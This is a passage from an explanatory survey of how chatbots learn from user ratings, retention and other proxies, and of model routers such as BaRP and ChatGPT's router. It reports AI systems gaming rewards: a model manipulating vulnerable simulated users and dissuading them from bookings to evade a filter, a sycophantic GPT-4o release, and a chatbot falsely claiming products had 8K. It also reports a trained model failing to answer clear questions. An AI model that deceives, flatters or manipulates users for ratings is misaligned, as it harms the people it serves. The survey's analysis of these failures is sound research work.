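Williams and colleagues tried two main repairs. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. The other was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tested filters based on a simple instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often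 helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the model from inventing bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, after a failed attempt to get film festival tickets, it suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the damage. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the model scored the same after training as before. A test that doesn't include the cues that trigger the behaviour is unlikely to detect it.

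The simulation shows that this kind of reward can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that would happen in a real service. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm, and the memories made those users fairly easy to identify. They found similar targeting with subtler clues, but those experiments made half the users vulnerable. The simulated users also rated their conversations reliably. If real users rate one message in 1,000 and 2 percent of them are vulnerable, a million messages would yield only about 20 ratings from that group. A large service would still collect plenty over time, but they would be mixed with ratings of conversations on every other topic. Williams and colleagues didn't test real people because of cost and ethical problems. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users gives feedback of this kind, which is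 plausible given how people rated flattering answers in the experiments with human participants.

### The case for learning from users

Paid raters have serious weaknesses too. Han and colleagues point out that raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. A rater also can't know whether a letter of condolence suits the family. Users bring their own tasks, including kinds no guideline anticipated, and keep doing so as their needs change. Their reactions are also free, so a company can learn from them continuously instead of paying for new labels.

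Raters can also be fooled or flattered, and Williams and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to raters too. But the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that raters share but can't tailor its behaviour to one person, as it can with a user whose history it has in memory.

How a company uses the reactions matters as much as where they come from. Engineers can use a cluster of thumbs-down on medical questions to find a real fault without training a model to avoid thumbs-down. Han and colleagues also propose using the Love score to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. This optimizes for the score less than training does, because it compares a few finished versions instead of shaping every answer. But it still favours whatever tone users have come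 to enjoy. Such a rule might have counted against OpenAI's return to the older, less flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

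## Chatbots selected for retention and other delayed outcomes

Meta chose hearts as a reward partly because they correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week. Other companies have used return visits more directly. Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, has a clear advantage over a thumbs-up because users who followed bad advice have had time to find out. But retention is measured long after a system has to choose its next reply, so the system still needs a faster proxy to learn from.

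### Chai's engagement selector

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for selecting the bots' replies. A six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels generated four replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one the user saw.

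The researchers labelled past replies automatically from what users did next. One label recorded whether the user kept chatting. Another recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, which the researchers took as a sign of dissatisfaction. The reward model learned to predict these labels.

Each new reward model first went through an A/B test of about twelve hours against the same chatbot without a selector. The test measured conversation length, the average number of messages a user sent per session. Only a reward model that beat the previous best on length went on to a thirty-day retention test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Each user had to stay with one version for the whole period, so the test could measure how a version affected retention but not how any single reply did.

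In a separate experiment, the researchers ran three reward models for thirty days, whatever their effect on length. The changes are relative to having no selector:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. Under the usual rule, the second model would probably never have reached the retention test, although it retained more users than the first. The difference in retention between the first and second models is about twice its margin of error, while the difference between the second and third is within its margin of error. Irvine and colleagues don't give the starting rate. If 10 percent of new users had been active on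 day 30 without a selector, the best result would correspond to about 13 percent. The paper still has placeholders for a few figures, so it is best read as an early report.

A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying a story, or that the bot keeps misunderstanding a request. A user's return a month later is better evidence of enjoyment, which is much of what people want from a bot that plays a fictional character. It is weaker evidence of benefit, because people also return out of habit or loneliness. The study measured use and star ratings, but not users' wellbeing or what they gave up to spend more time in the app.

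### Return visits and the choice of ChatGPT versions

Time spent is an even more ambiguous signal for ChatGPT, which is meant to be useful as well as pleasant. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company says it cares more about whether users did what they came for than about time or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people come back to something useful.

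Return visits influenced at least one decision about which version of a chatbot to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe this decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH, which was sycophantic, and withdrew it within days.

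Users preferred HH and returned daily at a higher rate, so adding the return rate did not protect against the error in users' ratings. A version that flatters people can easily raise both measures.

The same investigation describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that these correlations are not causal, and people who were already lonely may have used it more. Even so, a metric that counts heavy use as success would give these users the highest scores.

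In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

User numbers remained a company goal after that. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that losing subscribers was still a problem. A company-wide target gives the people who choose between model versions a reason to care about return visits, but it doesn't show how they choose. A January commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) expressed doubt that OpenAI could keep its promise not to optimise for time spent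 in ChatGPT. OpenAI could keep that promise and still optimise for how often people return, since someone can open an app twenty times a day for a minute each time.

### Predicting an outcome before it arrives

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and wants to learn from thirty-day retention. It has to make three million choices before it sees the first result. It could make those choices without feedback, or it could use an earlier signal as a proxy for retention.

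A surrogate index combines several early signals into a prediction of the late outcome. Analysts take past users whose outcome is already known and calculate

index(s, x) = average outcome of past users with early signals s and background x.

They then run a short experiment, compute the index for every user in it, and estimate the long-term effect as the average index under the new version minus the average under the old one.

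*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for using early signals to estimate a version's effect on a delayed outcome. The experiment must assign versions fairly, for instance at random. The link between the early signals and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the experiment. The third condition, called surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. Once the early signals and the user's background are known, knowing which version the user had must not help predict the outcome. In particular, the version may affect the outcome only through the measured signals.

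Surrogacy fails in this invented case. The early signal is whether a user's first chat is long, and the outcome is whether the user is active a month later. A new version ends every reply with a teasing question. This makes more first chats long, but it also wears people out, which the signal doesn't capture.

| | Old version | New version, predicted | New version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a long first chat | 50% | 70% | 70% |
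| Return rate after a long chat | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Return rate after a short chat | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall return rate | 30% | 34% | 27% |

The index predicts a gain of four points, but the service loses three. Collecting data from more users would make the prediction more precise without correcting it. Adding a measure of tiredness, such as how often people ignore the closing question, could correct the error, but someone would first have to suspect that tiredness mattered.

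Surrogacy can also fail even when the whole effect runs through the measured signals. For example, people with a lot of free time may chat longer and return more often. Long chats then look more valuable in past data than they are, and the index overstates the benefit of lengthening them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a change greatly increases engagement among subscribers who would have stayed anyway but slightly reduces it among those close to leaving, so average engagement rises while retention falls.

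In practice the method can still beat a simple proxy. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting rules tuned directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), based on tests at Netflix, argues that running more and shorter experiments is worth some loss of reliability. But both studies judge the index by how well it predicts the outcome the company was interested in. A perfect index for retention would remove the delay but would not make retention a better measure of benefit to users.

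### Learning from partial results at Spotify

A surrogate index usually uses early signals chosen in advance. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) instead developed a bandit that uses each piece of the outcome as it arrives. They designed it for podcast recommendation at Spotify, where the goal was to keep listeners returning to a show over 60 days. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) added theory and a large A/B test in an extended paper with the same main title.

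The method starts with listening records for older shows. From these it learns how a typical show performs on each of the 60 days and how strongly the days are correlated. When a new show comes out, the software updates its estimate for the whole period every day, including days that haven't happened yet. Suppose older shows average 6 days of listening per new listener, with a standard deviation of 2 between shows, and first-week listening has a correlation of 0.8 with the total. If a new show's first week is one standard deviation above average, and enough people tried it to measure this accurately, the estimate becomes

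6 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 days,

and the remaining uncertainty falls from 2 to 1.2. Thompson sampling then draws from this narrower distribution, so the system can begin to favour the show after a week while still allowing for a disappointing second month.

In simulations with real listening records for 200 shows, Zhang and colleagues compared the impatient bandit with two simpler learners. One used only whether listeners came back on the second day, and its regret grew steadily because that measure ranked the wrong shows highest. The other waited for complete results, so it learned nothing for 60 days. The impatient bandit did only slightly worse than an imaginary learner that saw every outcome immediately. Without the knowledge from older shows, however, it did no better than the learner that waited.

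The A/B test involved hundreds of millions of users over two months. Both versions ranked shows by

chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening if they do.

A show's score is the share of people who try it multiplied by the average number of days they play it. A show that 10 percent try and play on 3 days scores 0.30, and one that 6 percent try and play on 8 days scores 0.48. The control version estimated days of listening only from people who had found the show at least 60 days earlier, and used a standard figure for newer shows. The new version also used partial records from people who had found the show more recently. With it, 60-day listening time per recommendation seen rose by over 50 percent for recently released shows. For all shows on the shelf, listening time rose by more than 10 percent, although people tried slightly fewer new shows.

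The version in the A/B test always ranked shows by its best estimate and did not deliberately explore. The result therefore supports the forecasting method, but the evidence for the full bandit comes from simulations.

The method also suits podcasts better than chatbot replies. Thousands of people hear the same show, but most replies go to one person once, so a chat service can't build up a sixty-day record for them. It could use the method to compare a handful of models or styles, provided each user stayed with one long enough for its effect to show.

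### A reward that ranked the options backwards

An early signal can predict the outcome well for individual users and still rank the system's options in reverse. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, found signs of this in a marketplace app that used a bandit algorithm to choose among five push notifications. The company wanted conversions (purchases or similar actions) within 30 days, but the bandit learned from a same-day signal. Users who gave that signal were more likely to convert later. Across the five messages, however, the average signal and the average conversion rate had a correlation of about −0.8, so the bandit was learning to prefer the messages that converted worst.

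Both correlations can hold at once. People who open an app on the day they receive a message may be keener customers whichever message they got, while a sensational message may bring in many people who only want to see what it is about. Comparing users partly reflects how keen they already were, but a bandit chooses between messages, so the relevant comparison is between messages.

Five messages are too few to be conclusive, so the researchers built a simulation in which they knew the truth. In the simulation, the proxy's correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across individual users and −1.0 across the arms. Choosing arms by the proxy produced half as many conversions as choosing at random.

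They recommend first checking the direction across arms. Chai's results allow a rough version of this check. Across its three reward models, the rank correlation between conversation length and retention is −0.5. Including the version without a selector changes it to +0.4. With so few versions, neither number means much, but they give little support for using conversation length to choose between selectors.

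A reward must also occur often enough to learn from. Lee and colleagues compared two simulated rewards that favoured the same arms, one observed every time and the other only 10 percent of the time. The two looked equally good on a large fixed dataset, but when a bandit learned from them step by step, the frequent one was 50 percentage points ahead in the early stages. A heart on one message in 1,000 is therefore too rare to be a good signal for a system that has to adapt quickly.

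The researchers then used a reward chosen this way in a new test. Data from its randomly assigned messages again suggested that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. Adding a signal about app sessions roughly tripled the share of users who provided any feedback, without changing which messages the bandit preferred. But the test produced no overall business gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages being too alike for most users, which left no better option for any reward to find. They did not randomly compare the new reward with the old one, so they have not shown that the new one is better.

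### Judging advice after its simulated consequences

All these methods need real outcomes, even if only past ones. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses simulated outcomes instead. A person who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that guess, so an assistant can earn a better rating by raising false hopes. This no longer works if the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before rating the advice.

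In the main test, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The researchers define the shopper's utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature the shopper needs
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Paying 500 dollars when a suitable product cost 400 gives a utility of 0.8. If the shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, a chatbot that claims one does may please the shopper but leads to a utility of −1, while telling the truth leads to 0. One of the models trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. The version trained with hindsight said that none did.

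A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 such comparisons per task, made either straight after the conversation or after the shopper had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. They then had 200 people shop with one of the two resulting chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
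|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. An A/B test based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have found no difference between a chatbot that helped its users and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

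The simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator can run without access to the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can distort the simulated result. But an inaccurate simulator can still train a chatbot to give bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a risky investment will make money, the chatbot will earn good ratings for sincerely recommending it.

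Shopping is an easy case, because a table of product features shows whether the purchase was right. No such table exists for advice about leaving a job, so the simulator would have to invent the next year of someone's life. Even for shopping, the hindsight was incomplete. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so they could not rate a chatbot lower for talking them out of a suitable product.

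### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A much shorter forecast can still correct a common fault. When a request is vague, a model rewarded for its next reply tends to guess what the user wants, because a question contains no answer to reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for how the conversation goes afterwards. A language model, GPT-4o mini, plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average over such continuations of

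task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score.

The task score measures whether the final text, code or answer achieves the goal. The middle term penalises conversations that take a lot of reading and writing, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Another language model assigns the engagement score.

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how to treat punctuation. If the model writes the code immediately, 40 percent of continuations succeed, and the corrections bring the length penalty to 0.3. If it asks first, 80 percent succeed, and the penalty is 0.2. Ignoring engagement, writing the code immediately earns a reward of 0.1 and asking first earns 0.6. Composer's reward had made questions attractive because they avoided the risk of a bad edit. Here, a question earns more only if the simulated user's answer leads to a better result.

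The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared it with the original model and with the original instructed to ask clarifying questions. With simulated users, the trained model solved 16.5 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, the instructed version solved 12.5 percent, and the original solved 11 percent.

In the user study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent, and people spent 10.4 percent less time than with the original. Fifty-seven percent of its users gave their finished document one of the top scores, compared with 39 percent for the original. However, everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study didn't measure how soon people would have finished if they could stop at any time.

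Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. A separate test on questions about short texts suggests that the problem was more general. The model asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent before training, but it also failed to answer directly on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. A simulated user instructed to pursue the goal keeps answering needless questions. A real user may close the window, and unless the simulator imitates that, the reward will penalize questions too little.

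Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and computation. Two turns are enough to show that a user wanted the punctuation kept, but not whether a student has learned to solve the next problem alone or will have to come back and ask again. A retention metric would give a higher score for the student who comes back.

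## Model routers that trade quality against cost

A more capable model usually costs more to run and often takes longer to answer, and many requests don't need one. A model router is an output selector that sends each prompt to one of several models, for example a small, fast one for converting miles to kilometres and a large one for checking a contract. Its reward proxy usually combines a score for the answer's quality with a penalty for its price:

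reward = quality − λ × cost.

Suppose that on some kind of prompt, a large model has a quality of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, and a small model has a quality of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1.

| Penalty weight λ | Reward, large model | Reward, small model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The large model's answers are better by 0.1 and cost 0.5 more, so the preferred model changes when λ passes 0.2 (0.1/0.5). The answers are the same in every row. The designer decides which model counts as best by choosing λ, and feedback can't correct a bad choice because the learner takes λ as given.

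A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. A third model with a quality of 0.84 and a cost of 0.35 would not have the highest weighted sum at any λ, although it is the best choice for someone who wants the highest quality at a cost of at most 0.4.

The operator pays for the computation, while a user with a flat subscription pays nothing extra for a harder question but may have to wait for the answer. If the router's formula includes only money, the router can save the operator a lot without saving the user any money or time.

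### Learning from the chosen model's result

Many routers learn from tables that record how every candidate model did on every prompt. A live service has no such table, because it sees only the answer it requested. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, therefore designed a router called BaRP that trains on the chosen model's result alone. One training step goes as follows:

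1. The software takes a prompt and draws two random weights that add up to one, w for quality and 1 − w for cost.
2. A small network turns the weights and a numerical representation of the prompt into a probability for each model. The software draws one model according to these probabilities.
3. The software looks up the score and price of that model's answer and computes the reward, w × quality − (1 − w) × min(price/τ, 1). The constant τ is a price cap that puts cost on the same scale as quality.
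4. If the reward is above the average for the current batch of 32 prompts, training makes the same choice more likely for similar prompts and weights. If it is below, training makes the choice less likely. A bonus for varied choices keeps the router exploring.

Suppose w is 0.8 and the router picks a large model, which answers correctly at a scaled cost of 0.6. The reward is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68. If the average reward in the batch is 0.5, the router becomes more likely to pick the large model for similar prompts. A small model with a scaled cost of 0.1 might also have answered correctly, for a reward of 0.78, but the router can learn this only by trying the small model on such prompts.

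After training, the router always picks the model it assigns the highest probability. Because it was trained with many different weights, an operator can change the trade-off for each request without retraining. Wei and colleagues call the weights a user preference, although they mostly describe operators setting them.

The weights are harder to interpret than they look. Equal weights of 0.5 treat spending the full price cap, τ, as being as bad as getting a completely wrong answer instead of a perfect one. In the first example, they heavily favour the small model, which wins once the cost weight exceeds one sixth. Doubling τ would halve both scaled costs and raise that threshold to two sevenths.

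### BaRP's results

Wei and colleagues trained BaRP on five sets of questions, including school mathematics and general knowledge, and tested it on held-out questions from these sets and on three sets not used in training. They compared it with two routers that need results from all candidate models, RouterDC and GraphRouter, and with always using the smallest or the largest model.

| Method | Score, familiar tasks | Score, new tasks | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
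|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 34.5% | 29.1% | $0.05 |
| Largest model | 70.9% | 64.5% | $3.29 |
| RouterDC | 63.7% | 44.6% | $0.79 |
| GraphRouter | 63.8% | 52.5% | $0.94 |
| BaRP | 73.6% | 66.1% | $0.47 |

The paper reports GraphRouter's average on the familiar tasks as 65.4 percent, but the five scores it lists average 63.8. The headline gain of at least 12.46 percent over the other routers is measured against the higher figure, so it slightly understates the difference. The headline percentages are relative, so the 3.81 percent gain over the largest model on familiar tasks is 2.7 percentage points.

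Almost all of that gain comes from one task. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, BaRP scored 43.0 percent and the largest model scored 29.2. On the other four familiar tasks, BaRP averaged 81.2 percent and the largest model, GPT-4, averaged 81.3. On the new tasks, BaRP was ahead only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Natural Questions and HotpotQA used a different group of candidate models, without GPT-4, and the largest of them may not have been the best. The paper doesn't list each candidate's score on those two tasks, so always using some other model might have worked as well as routing.

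BaRP matched GPT-4 on the tasks where GPT-4 was available. More impressively, it cost a seventh as much across all eight tasks as always using the largest model. On a general-knowledge test where no candidate except GPT-4 scored above 66 percent, BaRP scored 81 percent, so it probably sent most of those questions to GPT-4. It could have saved more on school mathematics, where several cheaper models scored within a few points of GPT-4.

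When Wei and colleagues raised the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the average cost fell by about 80 percent, as intended, and scores declined most on Natural Questions and the general-knowledge test. With equal weights, BaRP scored 74 percent, compared with 62 to 66 percent for three standard bandit algorithms, including LinUCB, but those algorithms chose cheaper models. The paper gives each method's average score and cost but not the combined reward that all of them were designed to maximise.

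The quality scores come from existing benchmark records, in which either software checked whether an answer matched the correct one or GPT-4 rated it. The experiments' software drew the preferences at random, so neither the scores nor the preferences came from users. The results therefore show that a router can follow a stated trade-off between benchmark score and price, but not whether people would find the answers more useful or which trade-off they would choose. Some other routers learn from people's choices between two answers or from a small number of ratings.

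The training also gave BaRP more information than a live service would have. It went through the same questions 100 times and sampled a model each time, so BaRP could learn from several models' results on one question, while a live service usually gets one attempt at each request. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that learning from fixed records differs from learning continuously, and that their reward leaves out waiting time and treats each prompt separately from the rest of a conversation.

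### ChatGPT's router

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a router to hundreds of millions of people through ChatGPT. GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, and a router that chose between them. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI also wrote that it kept training the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness.

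OpenAI hasn't published how it weights these signals or whether the reward includes a price penalty. None of the three signals it listed is a cost, but it introduced the list with "including", so there may be others. It did disclose one direct limit on spending, a switch to smaller versions of the models once users reached their usage limits.

OpenAI meant the router to replace a menu of models that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". But Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users resented losing control. Within days, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faulty routing. It soon added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Altman expected most people to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

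The complaints had several causes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose working routines had broken or who suspected they were getting cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o as they would a friend, including one who credited it with help through anxiety and depression. A router trained to recognise hard questions can't satisfy users who want a particular personality. Altman admitted that removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

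Altman also reported that the share using reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These figures suggest that many people hadn't been using a better model because they didn't know when to select it. They don't show how many of the slower answers were better, or worth the wait.

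### Routing sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing the router for sensitive or emotional conversations. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system might switch partway through such a conversation to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for the context. The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

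On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the fast model now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, so the router would send them to the fast model to help people sooner. A reasoning model is therefore not always the safer choice, and a faster response is itself valuable to someone in distress.

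Safety routing overrides the user's choice of model, which makes model switching a dangerous training signal. The users most upset by a switch away from GPT-4o may be those most attached to it. If the router learned from their attempts to switch back, it could learn to leave them with the model that OpenAI considered less suitable. To avoid this, a company would have to exclude those switches from the reward or enforce safety through a separate rule that user preferences can't outweigh.

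### The withdrawal for free users

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and its cheapest subscription, Go, to reasoning models. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the change was made "to maximize choice". The company also told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

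The Decoder's summary of WIRED's report adds an unnamed source's explanation that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. This is plausible, especially since an internal memo that autumn had set a target for daily users, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. With the change, OpenAI also stopped rerouting distressed free users to other models, on the grounds that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

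Commentators inferred that OpenAI wanted to save money. Gizmodo presented the change as cost-cutting, and The Decoder pointed out that sending more questions to expensive models costs OpenAI more. In August, Platformer had guessed the opposite, that companies would use routers to push people towards the cheapest option. The router could give a cheaper model to a subscriber who used to pick a reasoning model for everything, while it gave a more expensive one to a free user who had never touched the menu. Altman's figures suggest that the second effect was larger. But reasoning increases both the cost and the wait, so OpenAI may have made the change to reduce either one.

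The reported fall in daily users also shows how a router could score well on the signals OpenAI named and still drive people away. Suppose the reasoning model satisfies 90 percent of people who wait for its answer, and the fast model satisfies 80 percent. If a fifth of users leave during the wait, the reasoning model satisfies only 72 percent of everyone who asked. Measured correctness would still favour the reasoning model, and so would a preference rate based on people who read the answers.

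Daily use is no better as the only measure, since it also favoured the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### What ChatGPT does now

OpenAI removed automatic switching for paying users too. It made the feature an optional setting in March 2026 and retired it for Plus and Pro on September 14. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October, the Instant setting on these plans no longer moves to a higher thinking level for complex requests. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" doesn't change the level either, although the original router used such requests as an input. Subscribers choose the level with a slider, and free users can press a Think button. Business customers still have a setting that adds thinking automatically.

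The choice is also less often between different models. Since August 2026, a single model has handled both quick replies and longer reasoning for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI had announced this plan in 2025. In late November, it began bringing a version of its newer GPT-6.2 Sol to the main chat tab, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026).

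ChatGPT still makes some of these decisions itself. It can switch models for safety, and may also do so when people reach a limit. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced "Fast answers", which lets ChatGPT respond more quickly to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. These answers don't use the person's memory or past chats, and users can turn the feature off. In voice conversations, ChatGPT can use a stronger model to search or reason through something difficult.

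### What a manual switch reveals

A user who switches from a reasoning model to a fast one is most likely impatient, but the reasoning model may also have been wrong or too formal. The user may also have moved on to an easier question, or be saving a limited allowance. A switch to GPT-4o in August 2025 could have reflected attachment to the model, a preference for its tone or a work routine built around it. If the router counts every switch as evidence that it chose the wrong model, it will learn a mixture of these reasons.

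The timing of a switch between models helps explain it. Someone who switches before asking anything is acting on an expectation, whereas someone who regenerates an answer with a different model, as ChatGPT's retry menu allows, has seen a result and wants another. A harder topic can't explain the second kind of switch, because the question stays the same, but the switch doesn't show whether the new answer was more accurate. A service could occasionally ask users whether they wanted more speed, a different tone or a better answer, though they may not know that the first answer was wrong.

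Users who switch models are unusual. Fewer than 1 percent of free users used reasoning models before the router arrived, and The Decoder noted in August 2026 that people largely ignored the model menu. Staying with the default is therefore weak evidence of satisfaction. A router trained on switches would learn mostly from people who know the models well and apply their preferences to everyone else.

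Another reason speed influences these signals more than accuracy does is that users notice delays but miss many errors. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two settings because it had found that users preferred faster responses. Users' reactions would have looked much the same whether the faster answers were just as good or contained a few more mistakes that nobody noticed.

### What user choice leaves undecided

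Letting people choose helps because they know whether they need an answer in ten seconds or can wait ten minutes, and whether a mistake would be embarrassing or harmless. A designer can't capture that knowledge in a single λ. A visible control also lets people disagree with the service's judgment instead of guessing why an answer seems worse than yesterday's.

But users can only state how much they care about quality. They often can't tell in advance whether a question needs a stronger model, so the router has to predict this. In BaRP, the person setting the weights controls the trade-off, but the system still measures quality by benchmark score. A user who asks for the highest quality gets the model with the highest expected score, even if they would have preferred another model's explanation.

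Most people also keep the default model, so OpenAI has to decide what it should be. Making Instant the default for free users was a routing decision too, because it sent every prompt to the same model by default. To judge that decision, OpenAI needs to measure how well Instant serves people who never open the menu.

Under a flat subscription, extra thinking takes more of the user's time but adds nothing to the bill, so some users will request it for trivial questions and the operator will have to ration it. ChatGPT does this with usage limits. Like a price, these limits lead people to save their allowance for questions they expect to be hard, but they may misjudge which questions those are.

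The company also decides what each setting does. When OpenAI reduced thinking time in January 2026, it accidentally reduced the Extended setting too and didn't restore it until February 4. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it than before under the same label.

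## Selectors that learn from pairwise comparisons

When a user switches models, the service has to guess why. It can get a clearer signal by showing the user two answers to the same prompt and asking which one they prefer. Because the user and prompt are the same for both answers, differences between users or prompts can't explain the choice.

*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that people are more confident comparing two answers than scoring one out of ten. Comparisons also remove differences in how people use a scale. Suppose a strict user would give two answers 6 and 4, and a generous user would give them 9 and 7. If the strict user rates only the better answer and the generous user rates only the worse one, the worse answer gets the higher score, 7 to 6. Both users would pick the better answer if they compared the two.

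A comparison also records only which answer the user preferred. The winning answer may still be useless, and a user with a slight preference counts as much as one whom the losing answer would have harmed.

### From choices to utilities

The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, connects choices to utilities:

chance that the user prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))),

where u is the answer's utility to the user. Developers commonly use the same formula to train reward models. If the utilities are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A gap of 0.5 gives 62 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

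With a gap of 0.5, the worse answer still wins 38 percent of the time, so a single choice is weak evidence. Over 25 independent comparisons, the better answer wins the majority about nine times in ten.

The formula can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's and B's is 0.5 higher than C's, A should beat C 73 percent of the time. This assumes that a single scale can describe people's preferences. The assumption fails if people prefer A to B for brevity, B to C for accuracy and C to A for warmth.

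### Two arms and one preference

In a contextual dueling bandit, the algorithm sees the prompt, picks two arms and observes only which one the user prefers. Chiang and colleagues define the regret in each round over both arms:

regret = u(best) − (u(first) + u(second)) / 2.

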